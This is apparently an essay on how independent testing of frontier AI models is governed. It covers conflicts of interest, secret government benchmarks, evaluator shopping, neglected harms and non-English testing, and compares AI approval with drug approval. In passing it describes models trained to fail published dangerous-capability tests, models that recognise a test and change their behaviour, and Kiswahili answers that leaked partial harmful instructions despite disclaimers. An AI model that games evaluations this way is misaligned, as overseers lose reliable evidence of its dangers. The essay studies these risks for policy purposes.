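The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy, including in choosing which risks to test, because they are independent and have no conflicts of interest. AISI has a good claim to independence because developers don't pay its salaries, but it isn't fully independent of a company if it needs that company's permission to test an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing and didn't cover every frontier company.

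Politicians can also redirect an institute, as the changes of leadership at CAISSI showed. A defender could say that a public mandate allows this, because voters choose the government that sets the priorities. That is a good defence of moving money from biology to cyber offence, but it doesn't justify hiding results from voters, who then can't judge the choice.

A government could also use testing against companies it dislikes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that involving officials in early-access decisions could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this worry some basis.

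### Experts whom nobody elected

Many Americans seem comfortable with experts setting rules for AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% would trust independent subject matter experts to develop guardrails. Fathom, which published the poll, promotes independent verification organisations, so it has an interest in the result. Trusting experts in general is also different from choosing the particular biologists who write a virology test.

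The lack of a mandate matters little while a list is only advice, because a developer can ignore it and another group can publish a better one. It matters more once officials adopt the list, as the European Commission may do with the Virology Capabilities Test. Officials then need to be able to explain their choice and to replace the test if critics find a fault in it.

Experts may also share blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues cite research warning of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff move in the same social circles and have similar ideas about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when the outside evaluators working with leading laboratories appeared to focus exclusively on extreme risks.

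Some people who share those concerns about extreme risks are also unhappy with the evaluators. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by a writer worried about human extinction, argues that the safety community's work on evaluations ended up helping AI companies. For example, a company could cite an outside test as reassurance while keeping full control over the release. This danger is greatest when evaluators can't publish their own account.

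### Secret questions and secret rules

Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training a model on them. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) contrasts tests that can be cheated this way with car crash tests, which are much harder to cheat on. For dangerous capabilities, a developer could also train a model to fail the published questions.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but she objects that the order provides no independent check on the people who use it. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Ropes & Gray adds that the criteria won't go through the usual public comment process.

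Officials could answer much of this criticism without publishing the test questions. Auditors with security clearance could check whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company and whether its tests measure what they are supposed to. A developer that disputed a result could ask them to review it. The public would still have to trust the auditors, but would no longer depend entirely on the agency that wrote the tests.

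### Staff who move and companies that pay

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, discloses that six of its 18 writers and advisers have since changed employer. One joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one California's Office of Emergency Services. Two went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

These moves don't show that anyone softened the report to get a job, since a company may hire someone because it already agrees with their views. The move to the state office could even strengthen oversight by giving officials more expertise.

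People who advise governments on checking developers may later work for those developers. This gives them a reason to avoid offending possible employers, even if they never act on it. It would help to know whether anyone was discussing a job while working on the report, which a list of past and present employers wouldn't include. Advisers could disclose such discussions and step aside from work that affects the company.

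Excluding everyone with industry experience would be a poor solution because few people know how to test these models. It can also give officials a convenient reason to remove someone such as Collin Burns, who had already given up his Anthropic shares.

The conflict of interest is more direct when a company both chooses and pays its evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

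Letting a company choose which evaluator's report to publish can make a false clearance much more likely. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. A company that had to use one assigned evaluator would get a false clearance one time in five. If it could consult all five and publish only the most favourable report, it would get one about two times in three.

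Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, and from assessing companies in which they or their close relatives hold shares. The fund is the most important part, because developers would pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Some of these researchers also have a stake in the subject, since they belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from a larger market.

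### Whose harms count

Most American proposals for independent verification of frontier models concentrate on mass-casualty risks. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They argue that this focus puts the developers' priorities ahead of harms that are already common.

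Some evidence suggests that the public has broader concerns. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the organization held six structured discussions in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, and found widespread concern about fairness and misinformation. But people who worry about fairness don't necessarily want fewer tests for pandemic risks.

A narrow list is defensible. A pandemic can't be undone, and the few people who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons would get less done if they also had to test for everything else. Discrimination also depends heavily on how an organisation uses a model. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might screen job applicants for one company and draft emails for another, and only the first use may need an independent check. Discrimination probably belongs on a separate list for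 those uses, with its own legal force, and leaving it off both lists would be much harder to defend than leaving it off the narrow one.

The case for listing manipulation as a dangerous capability is stronger, because the ability to persuade is a property of the model that evaluators can at least partly measure before release. The effects of that ability are harder to predict, but the same is true of a model's virology ability.

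Thresholds based on money also favour rich countries. Suppose a model helps criminals steal a month's income from each victim. Losses reach $1 billion after 200,000 victims if each earns $5,000 a month, but only after 10 million if each earns $100, even though every victim loses the same share of their income. A threshold based on a single incident may also miss fraud spread over many small thefts.

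People in poorer countries have little say over how institutes test for such harms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. In the third, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, bringing local concerns into the tests. But Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and their institutes' framework governed the scoring and analysis. The published records don't show Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

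The records don't show Canada running a model either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. They also don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run one. Still, a country that supplies questions but can't run the tests depends on others to repeat them when a new model appears.

This affects the tests' reliability as well as their fairness. The automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In an earlier exercise, models answering in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave partial harmful instructions. An attacker can choose any language, so even a list limited to mass-casualty risks needs testers who can recognise dangerous help in languages other than English.

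An elected legislature only partly solves the problem of representation. The people who wrote SB 53 answer to voters in California, but not to Kenyans who use the same models or are harmed by them.

### Proposals for sharing the job

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made two recommendations for the classified testing process. It objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

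A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. FAS would also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model.

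The research centres could catch technical errors, but they wouldn't be independent of the Defense Department, which contains the NSA and pays for much of the centres' work. Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the department, would have little reason to consider them more impartial. An earlier FAS proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a similar centre for the Commerce Department. It would be better to put the assessors there, although the White House could still influence that centre.

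Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be simpler and wouldn't expose any test questions. A hospital or bank that the government turned down could then at least argue that it met the criteria.

In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a different remedy, an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators. It would set priorities, share out evaluations, accredit evaluators and develop standards. The consortium could notice if five groups were testing virology and none were testing manipulation in Hindi. It could also be more open than NTI's current working group, which doesn't publish its membership.

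But developers would help run the consortium that decides how evaluators test their models. They should have to supply information and be able to object to a flawed test, but they shouldn't vote on thresholds or on who evaluates them. The consortium would also have no public mandate, so governments would still have to decide which of its recommendations to make compulsory. To avoid repeating the division of work in the joint exercises, the consortium would need to give members direct access to models and let them lead part of the testing, as Adan and colleagues recommend.

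Formal standards bodies offer clearer procedures. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes an EU taskforce that would regularly update evaluation standards, approve outside evaluators and audit the methods of both developers and the AI Office. Under one version, the taskforce's members would have to be independent of industry. Companies could then argue about a published standard before it affected a particular model.

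The main difficulty is that evaluators don't yet agree on what many tests measure. Abdu and Jacobs argue in *The Standards Metaphor* that AI evaluation metrics sound objective but are poorly defined and carry political assumptions. A standards body could give a weak test undeserved authority. Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing requirements gradually as methods improve, and requiring evaluators to say when no reliable method exists. A first standard could therefore cover disclosure, elicitation and conflicts of interest, and set most pass marks only once there is better evidence for them.

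### What drug approval can and can't teach

A regulator can use a company's knowledge and money without letting it make the final decision, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. Drug companies run clinical trials and, since 1992, have paid fees that help fund the agency's review of the results, but the FDA decides whether they may sell the drug. Hickok notes that drug approvals, like other public safety decisions, involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

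Much of this would work for AI. Developers could pay a fee, run agreed tests and hand over the results, while a public body judged the evidence and repeated the most important tests. The FDA also asks companies for evidence that their laboratory methods suit their purpose. Evaluators of AI models need to show the same for their tasks, because a precise score on a poor proxy task is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

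The comparison fails in other respects. A company asks for approval of a drug to treat a particular condition, so the FDA knows which benefits and side effects to look for, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use to guide testing. A model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a drug can't do. After release, a developer can give a model new tools that make it more capable, so a single approval would soon become outdated.

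Drugs and AI models also put different people at risk. Patients usually accept a drug's side effects in return for a possible benefit, and the FDA weighs one against the other. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model. An AI regulator would have to decide how much danger people should face for benefits that mostly go to others, and clinical expertise offers little help with that.
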